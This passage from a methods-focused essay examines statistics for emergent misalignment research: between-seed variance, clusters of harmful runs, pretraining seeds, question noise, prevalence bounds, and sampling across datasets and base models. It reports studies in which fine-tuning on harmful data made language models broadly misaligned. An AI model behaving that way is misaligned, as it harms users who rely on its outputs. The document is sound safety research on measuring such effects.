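Two other measures changed little between the three seeds. The score for how much of the reasoning was in Greek was 1.00, its maximum, for all three, and the median length of the reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that these behavioural measures are stable when the seed changes, even though the same change makes accuracy unusable.

The paper acknowledges that the language score is at its ceiling, which in itself reduces variation between runs. The training examples also directly demonstrated reasoning in Greek, so runs should agree on this behaviour.

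They consider reasoning length the stronger evidence, although its standard deviation between runs was 7% of its mean, about the same as the 6% for accuracy. Length is more useful because fine-tuning changed it so much. The base model's median was 1,010 words, so the effect of training is around 80 times the standard deviation between runs, while no accuracy effect reached twice the standard deviation for accuracy. A few runs can support a conclusion even if the measure is not unusually steady, provided the effect is far larger than the spread.

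The behavioural measures were not all stable either. The share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. A misalignment rate is probably more like this measure than like the language of the reasoning, because it usually lies well away from 0% and 100%, and the training examples do not directly show the model how to behave on the test prompts.

The collapse with seed 43 was also concentrated in one part of the test. If the average gives the three subjects equal weight, the fall in the logic score accounts for 6.9 of the 7.5 points between seeds 42 and 43. In the logic questions, the model has to label a statement true, false or unknown. Changing the seed cut the share of true statements that one model labelled correctly from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" instead, and did not affect the other two classes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret this as a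 shift in the model's default answer rather than a loss of reasoning ability. A small change in the threshold for answering "unknown" can change the score a lot when many questions are close to that threshold.

All three runs used the same mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Changing the seed may change which subnetworks training updates, which could make results from such models vary unusually widely between runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did not test a model without this design.

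Training runs with similar average scores can still answer individual questions differently. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was 85.05% with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, yet two runs typically disagreed on about 5% of the questions. A single model answer quoted in an alignment paper is therefore less repeatable across runs than the overall rate.

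### Runs that fall into two clusters

Kirouane and Petrocheilos observe that the scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 look more like two successful runs and one failure than like scatter around an average. They suggest that roughly one run in three may land about eight points low. With one failure in three runs, the 95% interval for the failure rate extends from under 1% to 91%, so this fraction is little more than a guess. Their interval for the standard deviation assumes that scores are normally distributed, which is doubtful if some runs fail.

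Zhou and colleagues' runs probably also split into a low-scoring and a high-scoring group on one version of RTE, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another. The five runs on that version averaged 69.6% with a standard deviation of 18.2 points. On another version of the task, the average was 84%. Two runs near chance at 48% and three at 84% would give an average of 69.6% and a standard deviation of 17.6 points. If that is what happened, no run scored within 14 points of the average.

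The BERT runs also divide into groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and colleagues on the 100 models from McCoy and colleagues' experiment. The models that handled word order relatively well and those that relied on the shortcut lay in separate basins of the loss landscape. A basin is a region of weights with low loss, and moving between basins means passing through weights that fit the data worse. The two groups had settled on different solutions rather than better and worse versions of the same one.

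A mean and standard deviation describe results badly when runs fall into two distinct groups. Suppose that 80% of a recipe's runs have a misalignment rate of 5% and the other 20% have a rate of 45%. The mean is 13% and the standard deviation is 16 points, but no run has a rate near 13%. Any one of these models, if deployed, would be either mostly harmless or very harmful.

Small experiments will often miss the harmful cluster. With three runs, there is a 51% chance that all of them come from the 5% cluster. The researchers would then see almost no variation between runs, estimate τ at close to zero, and report a narrow interval around 5% that excludes the true mean. With five runs, the chance of missing the harmful cluster is 33%. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

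When runs form clusters, a treatment can also change the mean by moving runs from one cluster to another. If harmful data raised the share of runs in the high cluster from 20% to 40%, the mean would rise from 13% to 21%, the same increase as if the data made every run eight points worse. These effects have different practical consequences, and only the results of individual runs can distinguish them. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, for example, changing the seed switched two models between learning patterns, which an average of the two seeds would have concealed.

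### The seed of the base model

Fine-tuning runs usually share a base model, which itself came from one random pretraining run. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied how much that earlier run matters. Repeatedly pretraining a large model would cost far too much, so they built a small artificial world in which they could run pretraining 278 times.

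Yang and Park pretrained 278 copies of a small six-layer model on geometric facts about a world of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two cities. The copies differed only in their initial weights and data order. The training text never gives a real city's coordinates, so each copy has to work out something like a map from the facts. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each copy on the new task of calculating the angle between two lines that each join two cities.

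In each fine-tuning example, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The generalization test mixed cities from the two regions, so a model could pass it only if it had placed both on a common map. The final pretraining losses of the 278 models lay within a 5% band, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 62 scored above 0.205, the level Yang and Park took as evidence of any generalization, and three reached 0.40.

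Neither pretraining loss nor accuracy on familiar kinds of questions predicted which runs would generalize well. Of the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss, two were among the 15 best at generalizing, about as many as random selection would give. Median accuracy on new questions of the familiar kind was 0.89, and models that never generalized did as well on those questions as models that generalized. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the models from checkpoints with almost identical loss, accuracy on mixed questions still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

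They fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen pretrained models ten times each to separate the two sources of chance. The pretraining seed accounted for 73.6% of the variance in generalization. This is the intraclass correlation again, with pretrained models as the groups and fine-tuning runs as their members. The share was 89.9% in a second set of seven models, each fine-tuned 14 times. Those seven were picked to cover the range from poor to excellent, which inflates the variance between them, so 73.6% is the better estimate for a typical set of seeds.

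The fine-tuning seed mattered most for borderline models. One of the seven pretrained models scored from 0.09 to 0.31 depending on its fine-tuning seed, while the two poor models never exceeded 0.10. Between-run variance can therefore depend on the base model as well as the recipe, so a τ measured on one base model may be wrong for another.

Yang and Park also investigated why some runs did better than others. They trained poor models to imitate the internal activations of a very good one, and kept this objective during fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from below 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.27 in the two models tested. Training the same models to imitate the good model's outputs left them at 0.07. The difference between seeds thus lay in how the models represented the cities internally, which was hardly visible in their ordinary outputs.

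Yang and Park separated the components of the seed by combining the initial weights of ten runs with one another's data orders. A run's original score did not predict how well its weights would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other weights. This suggests that reusing the initial weights from a good run would not reliably produce more good runs, though each combination was pretrained only once.

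These effects should not be assumed to be the same size in large models. The artificial model is tiny, most copies fail the task, and the test depends on a single internal map. A large model trained on trillions of words may learn representations that vary less between seeds, or it may vary just as much in places nobody has tested. Yang and Park say they do not know whether the effect persists in larger models.

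Yang and Park have some evidence from real language models. They used Pythia, a family of small public models whose 160-million- and 410-million-parameter versions each come in ten copies with different pretraining seeds. They taught each copy facts about invented people and cities, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the smaller copies and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the larger ones. They fine-tuned each copy only once for this comparison, so the ranges include some variation from fine-tuning. The larger Pythia model also has only about one sixty-fifth as many parameters as Qwen3.8-27B.

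The spread among fine-tuning runs of one released model contains no information about how models from other pretraining runs would have responded to the same fine-tuning.

### Differences that come from the questions

Some apparent differences between runs come from the particular examples in the test set. Jordan trained image classifiers 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the 10,000 test images, and the standard deviation was 0.15 points. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. These runs had been lucky with particular images and were hardly any better at classifying images in general.

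Many images are close calls that some runs get right and others get wrong. Jordan describes one image that 36.2% of runs classified correctly and another that 60.7% did. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. With a limited set of images, such coin tosses make equally good runs score differently. Jordan removed their contribution with the formula

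τ² ≈ m/(m − 1) × [Var(run scores) − Σε(1 − ε)/m²]

where m is the number of test items and ε is the share of runs that get a given item wrong. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.033 points, so more than nine tenths of the variance in test scores came from the choice of images.

The corresponding problem in an alignment experiment is the variance from how particular runs respond to particular prompts, which is the γ² term in Judd and colleagues' formula. One run might misbehave when asked about ruling the world and another when a user complains of boredom, even though both would misbehave at the same rate over all possible prompts. Jordan's correction also works for sampled outputs if ε(1 − ε) is replaced with the variance of each prompt's misalignment rate across runs. A group with several runs can also try the split, checking whether the runs that look worst on half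 of the prompts also look worst on the other half. Neither check requires new training, but both are crude with three or four runs.

Jordan's conclusion has two exceptions, both relevant to alignment experiments. The first is unstable fine-tuning. Across 1,000 fine-tuning runs of each model, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller version of BERT and 2.08 for the larger one. The second is testing on data that differs from the training data. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. A mismatch between training and test data makes real differences between runs more likely, but those differences can still be small, as they were here.

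Zhang and colleagues' comparison of learning-rate schedules provides evidence about question noise in emergent misalignment itself. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. On the 24 questions from the original emergent misalignment research, the largest gap in favour of a run with lower training loss was 16 to 17 points out of 100. They report that it fell to between 2 and 5 points on sets of more than 200 questions.

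If the gaps came only from the choice of questions, they should be roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. The last column of the table applies this rule to the gap on 24 questions.

| Questions and score | Largest gap on 24 questions | Largest gap on the full set | Gap expected from question noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| General user questions, alignment | 9.9 | 4.1 (200 questions) | 3.4 |
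| General user questions, harmlessness | 18.8 | 4.1 (200 questions) | 6.5 |
| Harmfulness questions, alignment | 14.4 | 1.5 (320 questions) | 4.0 |
| Harmfulness questions, harmlessness | 15.7 | 2.1 (320 questions) | 4.3 |

In three of the four rows, the gap shrank faster than the rule predicts, so there is little sign of a lasting difference beyond the noise. Researchers who compare single runs on 24 questions could easily mistake a gap of this size for an effect of the recipe.

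But these results do not establish that runs of one recipe are nearly identical. The runs differed in learning-rate schedule as well as seed. The measure also leaves out many differences between runs, because lower training loss generally went with more misalignment and Zhang and colleagues counted only pairs that went against this trend. Two runs could differ by 20 points without being counted if the one with the lower loss was also the more misaligned. To find out how much of the spread is real, researchers would need to repeat one recipe with several seeds and score every run on a few hundred questions.

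## Which models a result speaks for

Suppose the group in the invented experiment draws 10,000 outputs from its one harmful model and labels 1,200 of them misaligned. It could report this result as a fact about that model, the recipe, the training data or language models in general. Each claim covers a different population, so each requires a different kind of replication.

| Claim | Population | What has to be repeated | What one run with 10,000 outputs contributes |
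|---|---|---|---|
| This trained model misbehaves 12% of the time | The model's possible outputs on a defined range of prompts | Prompts and outputs | An estimate with a standard error of 0.3 points, if every output answers a different prompt |
| This recipe can produce a misaligned model | All possible runs of the recipe | Nothing, after one clear case | Proof |
| This recipe produces a misaligned model in a given share of runs | All possible runs of the recipe | Runs | One positive result in one trial |
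| On average, this dataset causes more misalignment than that one | All possible runs of both recipes | Runs of both recipes | One side of the comparison, with no estimate of how much it varies |
| The effect holds across datasets, base models and scales | All the datasets, base models and scales the claim mentions | Datasets, base models and scales | One case |

### A rate for one model

An audit of a deployed chatbot concerns one set of weights, the one its users talk to. Auditors don't need a second training run, because it wouldn't provide any information about those weights. But they need many prompts, because the standard error of 0.3 points could be several times larger if the 10,000 outputs came from only 50 prompts.

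Trivial changes to a prompt can affect how harmful a model's answers are. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, added one or a few random tokens to the end of each of the eight standard questions on emergent misalignment and averaged the harmfulness scores of 30 answers to each version. Between versions of the same question, the average differed by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. Some of that range is noise. If single answers have a standard deviation of 40 points, chance alone would spread 200 such averages over about 40 points. But an audit that uses one wording per question could still be quite inaccurate.

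The audit result applies only as long as the developer keeps the same weights. If the developer retrains the model with the same recipe, the new model comes from a new run, and the old audit is one observation of what the recipe produces.

### One case proves that it can happen

Li and colleagues write that Betley's group discovered emergent misalignment by accident. That single case was enough to show that narrow fine-tuning can make a model broadly harmful, and no number of later runs without the effect can disprove it. The thousands of outputs support this claim by ruling out a few odd answers or judging mistakes as the cause.

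Existence claims are harder to interpret when the run was unusual. Suppose someone mistyped the learning rate, so that each update was ten times as large as intended. The learning rate is part of the recipe, so the run shows that the recipe with the mistyped rate can produce a misaligned model, but not whether the intended recipe can. How much the result matters depends on how likely other people are to train that way.

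Schreiber and Goldstein similarly call emergent misalignment as a whole "an avoidable training artifact". The lower learning rate removed most of GPT-4o's misalignment while preserving 97.7% of its performance on the coding task, which is good evidence that developers can avoid the effect. But this doesn't weaken the claim that the effect exists, and the misalignment appeared under the default setting, which developers will use unless they change it.

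The run may also be the worst of many. If a group trains 20 models and publishes the most misaligned one, the recipe still produced that model, but the group has to check it with fresh outputs. Suppose all 20 models have the same true rate of misaligned outputs as a fixed benchmark, and the group tests each against that benchmark at the 5% level. There is a 64% chance that at least one will look significantly worse through sampling luck alone. Sampling new outputs from the chosen model would expose such a fluke and cost only a few dollars.

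Selection biases claims about how common a behaviour is far more than claims that it exists. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related problem with public benchmarks, where some companies test many variants in private and publish the best score. Prompts can be selected too. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Betley's group chose its eight main questions after seeing that they produced interesting behaviour, and the misalignment rate was 20% on those questions, against 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Both figures show that the behaviour exists, but only the 6% is a fair estimate of how often it occurs.

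The most common difficulty is that an existence claim usually implies a cause. "Harmful medical data can produce a model that misbehaves 12% of the time" suggests that the data were responsible, but the control recipe may occasionally produce such a model too. One of Baines and colleagues' Gemma 3 27B controls followed the charter in 43% of decisions without having been trained on text about it, so a single charter-trained model at that rate would be very weak evidence that the training had an effect. As with Oksanen's experimental events, one run is convincing only when the effect is far too large for a control run to produce.

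### The share of runs that misbehave

A developer who plans to use a training recipe will want to know how often it produces a misaligned model. Let θ be the share of all possible runs of the recipe that do so, by some criterion fixed in advance, such as a rate of misaligned outputs above 10%. Each training run is then one trial with probability θ of producing a misaligned model.

The probability that all R runs are positive is θ^R. If they are all positive, the exact one-sided 95% lower bound on θ is 0.05^(1/R), the value at which this probability equals 5%. The bound is 5% for one run and 37% for three. If no runs are positive, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/R).

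| Runs | All positive: the share is at least | None positive: the share is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 22% | 78% |
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

These bounds don't depend on the number of outputs, as long as there are enough to classify each run correctly. They hold only if the group reports every run. One positive run out of one gives a lower bound of 5% on the share, but one out of twenty gives only 0.26%, so a group that hides nineteen negative runs overstates the bound by a factor of about twenty.

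Two seeds per model give only a rough estimate of how often training makes a model misaligned. Even if Schreiber and Goldstein classified every run correctly, the models they call consistently misaligned might become misaligned in as few as 22% of runs, and those that showed no effect on either seed might become misaligned in as many as 78%.

The consequences are most serious for safety treatments. One bad run is enough to show that a recipe can go wrong, but to show that a treatment reliably prevents this, researchers have to show that bad runs are rare, and a few good runs can't do that. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace during fine-tuning, none of the 2,100 outputs from three runs was misaligned. If the outputs were independent, each of those three models has a misalignment rate below about 0.4%. But with only three runs, the results are still consistent with a treatment that fails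 in up to 63% of runs.

That 63% is the worst case compatible with the data, not an estimate. The fall from 27.7% in the untreated runs is still strong evidence that the treatment lowers the average rate. Counting runs as simply misaligned or not discards much of that evidence. Even if all three untreated runs count as misaligned and none of the treated ones do, a split this favourable to the treatment would occur by chance one time in twenty.

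A group needs 59 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a treatment fails in fewer than 5% of runs, and 299 to show that it fails in fewer than 1%. At the Qwen3.8-27B prices, 59 runs with 1,000 outputs each would cost about $680, which is affordable for a recipe that many people will use. The same test may cost too much on a much larger model or with reinforcement learning.

A developer that will deploy only one model can test that model instead, which is cheaper. If 10,000 outputs on 10,000 different prompts contain no misbehaviour, the misbehaviour rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.03%, however often the treatment fails in other runs. If the test goes badly, the developer can train again. But when a paper recommends the treatment to other people, some of them may not test their own models this carefully.

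### Bayesian prevalence

In practice, a group may misclassify some of its runs. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, offer a way to allow for this, which they designed for experiments in psychology and neuroscience. Instead of averaging over participants, a researcher tests each one separately and counts the positive results. The prevalence, γ, is the share of the population that would give a true positive result in the same experiment. If the test has a false-positive rate of α, the share that tests positive is

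θ = (1 − γ)α + γ

People who show the effect account for the γ on the right, and false alarms among everyone else account for the rest.

False alarms weaken the bounds from small samples. If α is 5%, a population with no effect would still produce positives in 5% of runs. That equals the lower bound for one positive run, so the lower bound on the prevalence γ is zero. Three positives out of three still imply a prevalence of at least 34%, and ten out of ten imply at least 73%.

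The Bayesian version starts with a prior, a probability distribution for γ before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. With a flat prior, which treats every prevalence as equally likely, three positives out of three put γ above 45% with 95% probability. This is higher than the exact bound of 34% because the prior puts half its weight above 50%. For one positive run, the same calculation would give 19%, where the exact bound is zero. Ince, Kay and Schyns (2022) say in *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* that the method can't be applied to a single participant.

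They also say that the method works for deep neural networks, and their examples suit small studies. Positive results in 4 out of 5, 6 out of 10, 10 out of 20 and 22 out of 50 all give a lower bound on prevalence of about 25%. The 2021 paper argues that a few participants who each show an effect can be stronger evidence than a significant average effect across many. If nobody in the population had the effect, three or more positives out of five would occur by chance about once in 860 experiments. The paper gives roughly this figure for two out of five, but two or more positives would occur about once in 44.

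Training experiments don't fit the method perfectly. Ince and colleagues measure effects within a person, such as a difference in reaction time between two kinds of picture. The effect of a trigger in the prompt can likewise be measured within a single run, but the effect of training data can't, because each run gets only one dataset. Comparing outputs from one harmful run with outputs from one control run won't solve this. The test's false-positive rate depends on how much runs differ, and the method needs a known rate that is the same for every unit.

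Researchers can instead count how many runs in each arm exceed a fixed misalignment rate and compare the counts. In a simulation by Ince and colleagues, 45 of 60 people in one group tested positive and 11 of 40 in the other. They estimated a difference in prevalence of 49 percentage points, with an interval from 29 to 67.

The threshold should be a rate that matters in practice. If a run counts as positive whenever it differs significantly from some benchmark, a run that exceeds the benchmark by half a point will count once the group has sampled enough outputs, and the prevalence will rise as the group samples more. Ince and colleagues suggest calculating the prevalence at a range of thresholds, which shows how many runs are slightly affected and how many are severely affected.

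Prevalence can also reveal differences that don't show up in an average. Ince and colleagues simulated two groups with nearly the same mean effect. In one, everyone had an effect of around 4. In the other, three quarters had almost no effect and the rest had an effect of around 16. The means did not differ significantly in a t-test (p = 0.78), but the prevalence of positive results differed by 61 percentage points. Two training recipes could likewise have similar averages but different prevalence if the runs of one recipe fall into clusters.

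### The average effect of a dataset

Most comparisons in alignment papers concern averages, including the claim that harmful medical data cause more misalignment than correct data. König and colleagues define this quantity formally as the recipe-specific treatment effect. With Δ in place of their τ, which already stands for the standard deviation between runs here, it is

Δ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

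Here ψ is a training recipe, a is a change to it, such as swapping correct answers for harmful ones, and y is the outcome, such as the misalignment rate. The outcome is y(a) with the change and y(∅) without it. E is the expected value, the average over everything that varies by chance. König and colleagues write that the ideal experiment is to train many models with the change and many without it, and compare the average outcomes.

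They count random seeds as part of the recipe. Read literally, their definition then averages only over variation that remains once the seed is fixed, such as rounding errors. It therefore gives the effect of the data for one particular seed, which few people want to know. For a claim about a dataset, ψ has to exclude the seed, so that the average covers different adapter initialisations and data orders.

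One run per arm gives an unbiased estimate of Δ, since neither arm's run is more likely to be lucky, but it doesn't show how far off the estimate is. Kirouane and Petrocheilos write that all their early comparisons assumed a second run of a recipe would score the same as the first.

Zhang and colleagues built two datasets from the same chemistry questions on Stack Overflow, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. Both caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. A single run on each dataset would be enough to show that both can cause misalignment, provided the misalignment was clear. The claim that downvoted answers cause more is about averages across runs, so its strength depends on how much runs on the same answers differ.

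The effect also depends on the rest of the training recipe. Zhang and colleagues point out that many claims about which data cause more misalignment are made without considering simple training settings such as the learning rate. Since misalignment tends to rise as training loss falls, one dataset could look more harmful than another only because the model had learned more of it by the time training stopped. Running twenty seeds per dataset at one learning rate would measure this difference precisely but wouldn't reveal its cause. That would require comparing the datasets at several learning rates or at equal training loss.

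### Why more seeds do not replace more datasets

Papers often draw conclusions about "narrow fine-tuning" or "harmful data" from a handful of datasets. Li and colleagues tested how much these conclusions depend on the data by changing the format of three datasets while keeping their content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into a programming exercise in which the model completes a function that gives the same bad advice. The code format produced less misalignment than the conversational format in every model and dataset they tested, with an average drop of 52.5%.

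*An Emergent Mirage* also found that surface features of the data matter. A few aligned examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately. But after the researchers normalised the data while preserving their meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

A group that repeated the conversational recipe with a hundred seeds would never have noticed any of this. Suppose the effect of harmful data varies between datasets with a standard deviation of δ. With D datasets, R runs per arm for each and enough outputs to ignore sampling noise, the variance of the estimated average effect is

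δ²/D + 2τ²/(RD)

Extra runs shrink only the second term. If δ is eight points and τ is five, one dataset with ten runs per arm gives a standard error of 8.3 points for the average effect across datasets of this kind. A hundred runs per arm lower it only to 8.0, because adding runs on one dataset has the same kind of limit as sampling more outputs from one run. Splitting the original twenty runs across five datasets, with two runs per arm for each, lowers it to 4.2.

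Safety treatments can fail in the same way. Earlier research found that models trained on different harmful datasets share nearly the same "misalignment direction" in their activations, which researchers can remove to reduce misbehaviour. Li and colleagues found that this holds for similar datasets but not for all. The similarity between two directions is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. In the open model Olmo-3.1-32B, the similarity was 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, and −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code.

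The medical model gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised it to 15.3%. Someone who had tested the treatment only on advice datasets, no matter how many seeds they used, could have recommended it without knowing that it can more than triple misalignment elsewhere.

The choice of datasets therefore matters as much as their number. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment carries over more easily between subjects than between tasks. For instance, models trained to be bad tutors were much more misaligned on tutoring prompts in other subjects than models trained to write bad critiques were. Five datasets of bad advice on five subjects may thus be close to five versions of one dataset. A group making a claim about harmful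 data in general would learn more from one dataset each of advice, critiques and code.

### Other base models and scales

A base model is a further thing that a study can sample once or many times, and the seed of its pretraining run adds variation that no amount of fine-tuning can reveal. König and colleagues state what it takes to carry a result from one recipe ψ′ to another recipe ψ. The treatment effect has to be the same for both:

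Δ(a, y; ψ) = Δ(a, y; ψ′)

Experiments on ψ′ alone can't check this, however often someone repeats them.

Researchers usually make this assumption about size, because small models are cheaper to train. It sometimes holds. König and colleagues cite a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But a behaviour that appears only above a certain size can't be studied in smaller models. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, only models with more than 200 billion parameters were misaligned on both seeds. A group that used only smaller models might have concluded that training on insecure code is mostly harmless, and running more seeds would have made the group more confident in that conclusion.

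An average over many base models may not describe any of them. Schreiber and Goldstein report both seeds for eleven open models. Across these models, the mean gap between insecure and secure training is about 0.8 points, but the gap is 3.7 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and below 0.3 for six others, so the mean is little use to someone about to fine-tune one of them.

The type of training can also limit which models a result applies to. Privacy researchers often fine-tune a model on private text for several passes to estimate how much of it a model would leak after seeing it in pretraining. König and colleagues argue that this overestimates the leakage, because models usually forget text they saw once, early in pretraining. Fine-tuning experiments on misalignment might likewise overestimate the effect of harmful text in a pretraining corpus when they are used to predict it.

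### The generalizability crisis

Psychologists have argued about this problem at length. In *The generalizability crisis*, Tal Yarkoni observed that researchers routinely treat participants as a random sample from a population but rarely treat stimuli, tasks or research sites that way, even when their conclusions are meant to cover them all. Their error bars are then too small for their stated conclusions, and false positives can become far more common. An alignment paper that reports five seeds on one dataset and concludes something about "narrow fine-tuning" makes the same mistake, because the seeds correspond to participants and the dataset to a single stimulus.

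*There is no generalizability crisis* (2022), a published reply, rejects the diagnosis. It argues that psychology already has two established ways to judge how far a finding extends, by trying to refute a theory or by accumulating support for it. It also argues that Yarkoni's approach can't work because nobody can define the full set of ways to operationalize a psychological concept, and a concept is more than the set of its measurements.

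The objection has some merit for datasets. Nobody can list all possible narrowly harmful datasets, and the five that a group thinks of are not a random sample of them. The standard error of 4.2 points in the example above assumes that they are, so it is at best a rough guide. But the objection doesn't apply to training runs, because a computer can draw seeds at random and the population of possible runs of a recipe is well defined. The difficulty of sampling datasets therefore doesn't justify skipping seeds, though it does give authors a reason to name the datasets and base models they tested when they state their conclusion.

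Refuting a theory can also take fewer cases than estimating an average. A single well-tested exception would refute the claim that any narrowly harmful dataset makes any model broadly misaligned, and there are several likely exceptions among Schreiber and Goldstein's smaller models.

Another commentary on Yarkoni's article, *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021), argues that generalisation comes from theories that explain what the observations have in common, and that testing more settings can't replace such theories. Li and colleagues propose such a theory for emergent misalignment. They used the base model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each test prompt was from the training data. The fine-tuned model gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 across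 twelve combinations of model and dataset.

Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to twenty before computing the correlation, so it would be weaker for single prompts. Distance also failed to predict what happened when they added random tokens to a prompt. Still, the theory makes predictions about untried datasets, which a list of past results can't do. Testing a prediction would take several training runs on the new dataset, because if it failed in a single run, the cause could be either a wrong theory or an unlucky seed.

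## Arguments for few runs and many samples

Many researchers who train one model per condition know that runs differ. They can defend the practice by pointing to effects too large for chance to explain, to sciences that learned a great deal from very few experimental units, and to the cost of training.

### Effects too large for chance

Suppose a control model gives misaligned answers 0% of the time and a model trained on harmful data gives them 40% of the time. If runs of each recipe have a standard deviation of five points, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and the 40-point gap is more than five times that. Even with a standard deviation of eight points per recipe, near the top of the range in published experiments, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 2,500 experiments. Researchers can therefore interpret the gap without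 knowing the between-run variance exactly, as long as they have good reason to think that the standard deviation is well below 14 points, the level at which a 40-point gap would no longer be significant.

A control rate near zero strengthens the case for few runs, because rates can't be negative. If the control recipe averages 1% over all its runs, at most 2.5% of them can reach 40%, however the rates are distributed, since any more would push the average above 1%.

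The weakness is that one control run at 0% doesn't establish the control recipe's average, and the calculation with standard deviations assumes a normal distribution. Both the single-run estimate and the calculation can be wrong when runs fall into two clusters. In the earlier example, 80% of a recipe's runs had a misalignment rate of 5% and the rest had a rate of 45%. If the harmful and control data both produce that mixture, a single run from each arm will give rates 40 points apart 32% of the time, and the harmful arm will look worse in half of those cases. So about one experiment in six would show a 40-point effect of harmful data when there is no effect.

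*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found such clusters across seeds on several tasks, with larger models succeeding more often. A researcher who trains one small and one large model may therefore see what looks like a sudden breakthrough when only the odds of success have improved. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses Pythia models of five sizes, with ten seeds each, and traces these jumps to the point in training when a model learns the attention patterns a task requires. Models acquire these abilities in pretraining, so the results show that the premise can fail but not how often it fails for misalignment.

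The two seeds in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments allow a rough test of the large-effect argument. Only two single-run gaps exceeded 2.5 points on the 10-point scale. Both came from DeepSeek-V3.1, one with each seed, so the largest effect replicated. Two other effects looked fairly large in one run, at 2 to 2.5 points, but both shrank by about half with the other seed and lost significance.

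The size of a real effect can vary a lot between studies. On Betley's eight main questions, the misalignment rate was 20% originally and 7.5% in Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, though differences in scoring may explain part of the drop. A 40-point gap between two runs, with a between-run standard deviation of eight points, gives a 95% interval of 18 to 62 points for the average effect. The group can conclude that harmful training raises misalignment, provided that clusters are unlikely, but it has little idea how large the increase is.

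### A few people and thousands of trials

Psychophysicists study how perception depends on physical stimuli, such as how much contrast a person needs to see a pattern of stripes. They often test only two or three people over very many trials. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, defend this practice and note that vision science shows no sign of the replication crisis in social and cognitive psychology. In memory research, Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered the law of forgetting by testing only himself.

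In experiments with few participants and many trials each, every participant is a replication of the whole experiment. Smith and Little simulated response times for four people, with 400 trials per condition, including cases where only some of them had an effect. Tests on single individuals detected the effect more than 90% of the time, even when it was small. The power of a test on the group average fell from nearly 100% to about 30% if any of the four lacked the effect. The individual tests also showed differences between people that the group average hid.

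A training run resembles a participant in a vision science experiment in some respects. Researchers can draw thousands of outputs from it and report each run separately. But testing a few people many times works in vision science because measurements are precise, people differ little, and each person takes part in every condition.

A misalignment rate is precise only in a narrow sense because, unlike a contrast threshold, it combines answers that are wrong in different ways. Two runs can therefore have the same rate without having replicated the same behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on Betley's questions. For each pair, the researchers measured the difference on the behaviour where the two models had shifted most differently from their base models. The median difference was 0.28, four times what they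 got by testing one model on different samples of questions. The models were not all repeats of one recipe, so this is not an estimate of between-run variation.

Vision scientists also try to reduce differences between observers by using practised ones and adjusting the stimulus to each person's threshold, so that everyone finds the task equally hard. The nearest equivalent in fine-tuning would be to compare runs at the same training loss instead of the same step. That might help, but Yang and Park's models generalised very differently even when their pretraining losses were almost identical.

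The third condition matters most. A person can see both the high-contrast and the low-contrast stimulus, but a run gets only one training dataset, so in a comparison of datasets each run is like a participant who sees only one of the stimuli. Smith and Little themselves recommend more participants when the goal is to estimate a population average.

The usual trade-off between trials and participants in human experiments doesn't justify a single training run either. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2019), in *Power contours*, analysed eight kinds of psychology and neuroscience experiments and found more variance within participants than between them in every one. In a gambling task with a yes-or-no outcome, the standard deviation was 0.47 within people and 0.15 between them. Increasing the number of trials per person from 5 to 40 reduced the number of people needed for the same power from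 400 to 200, but further trials hardly helped.

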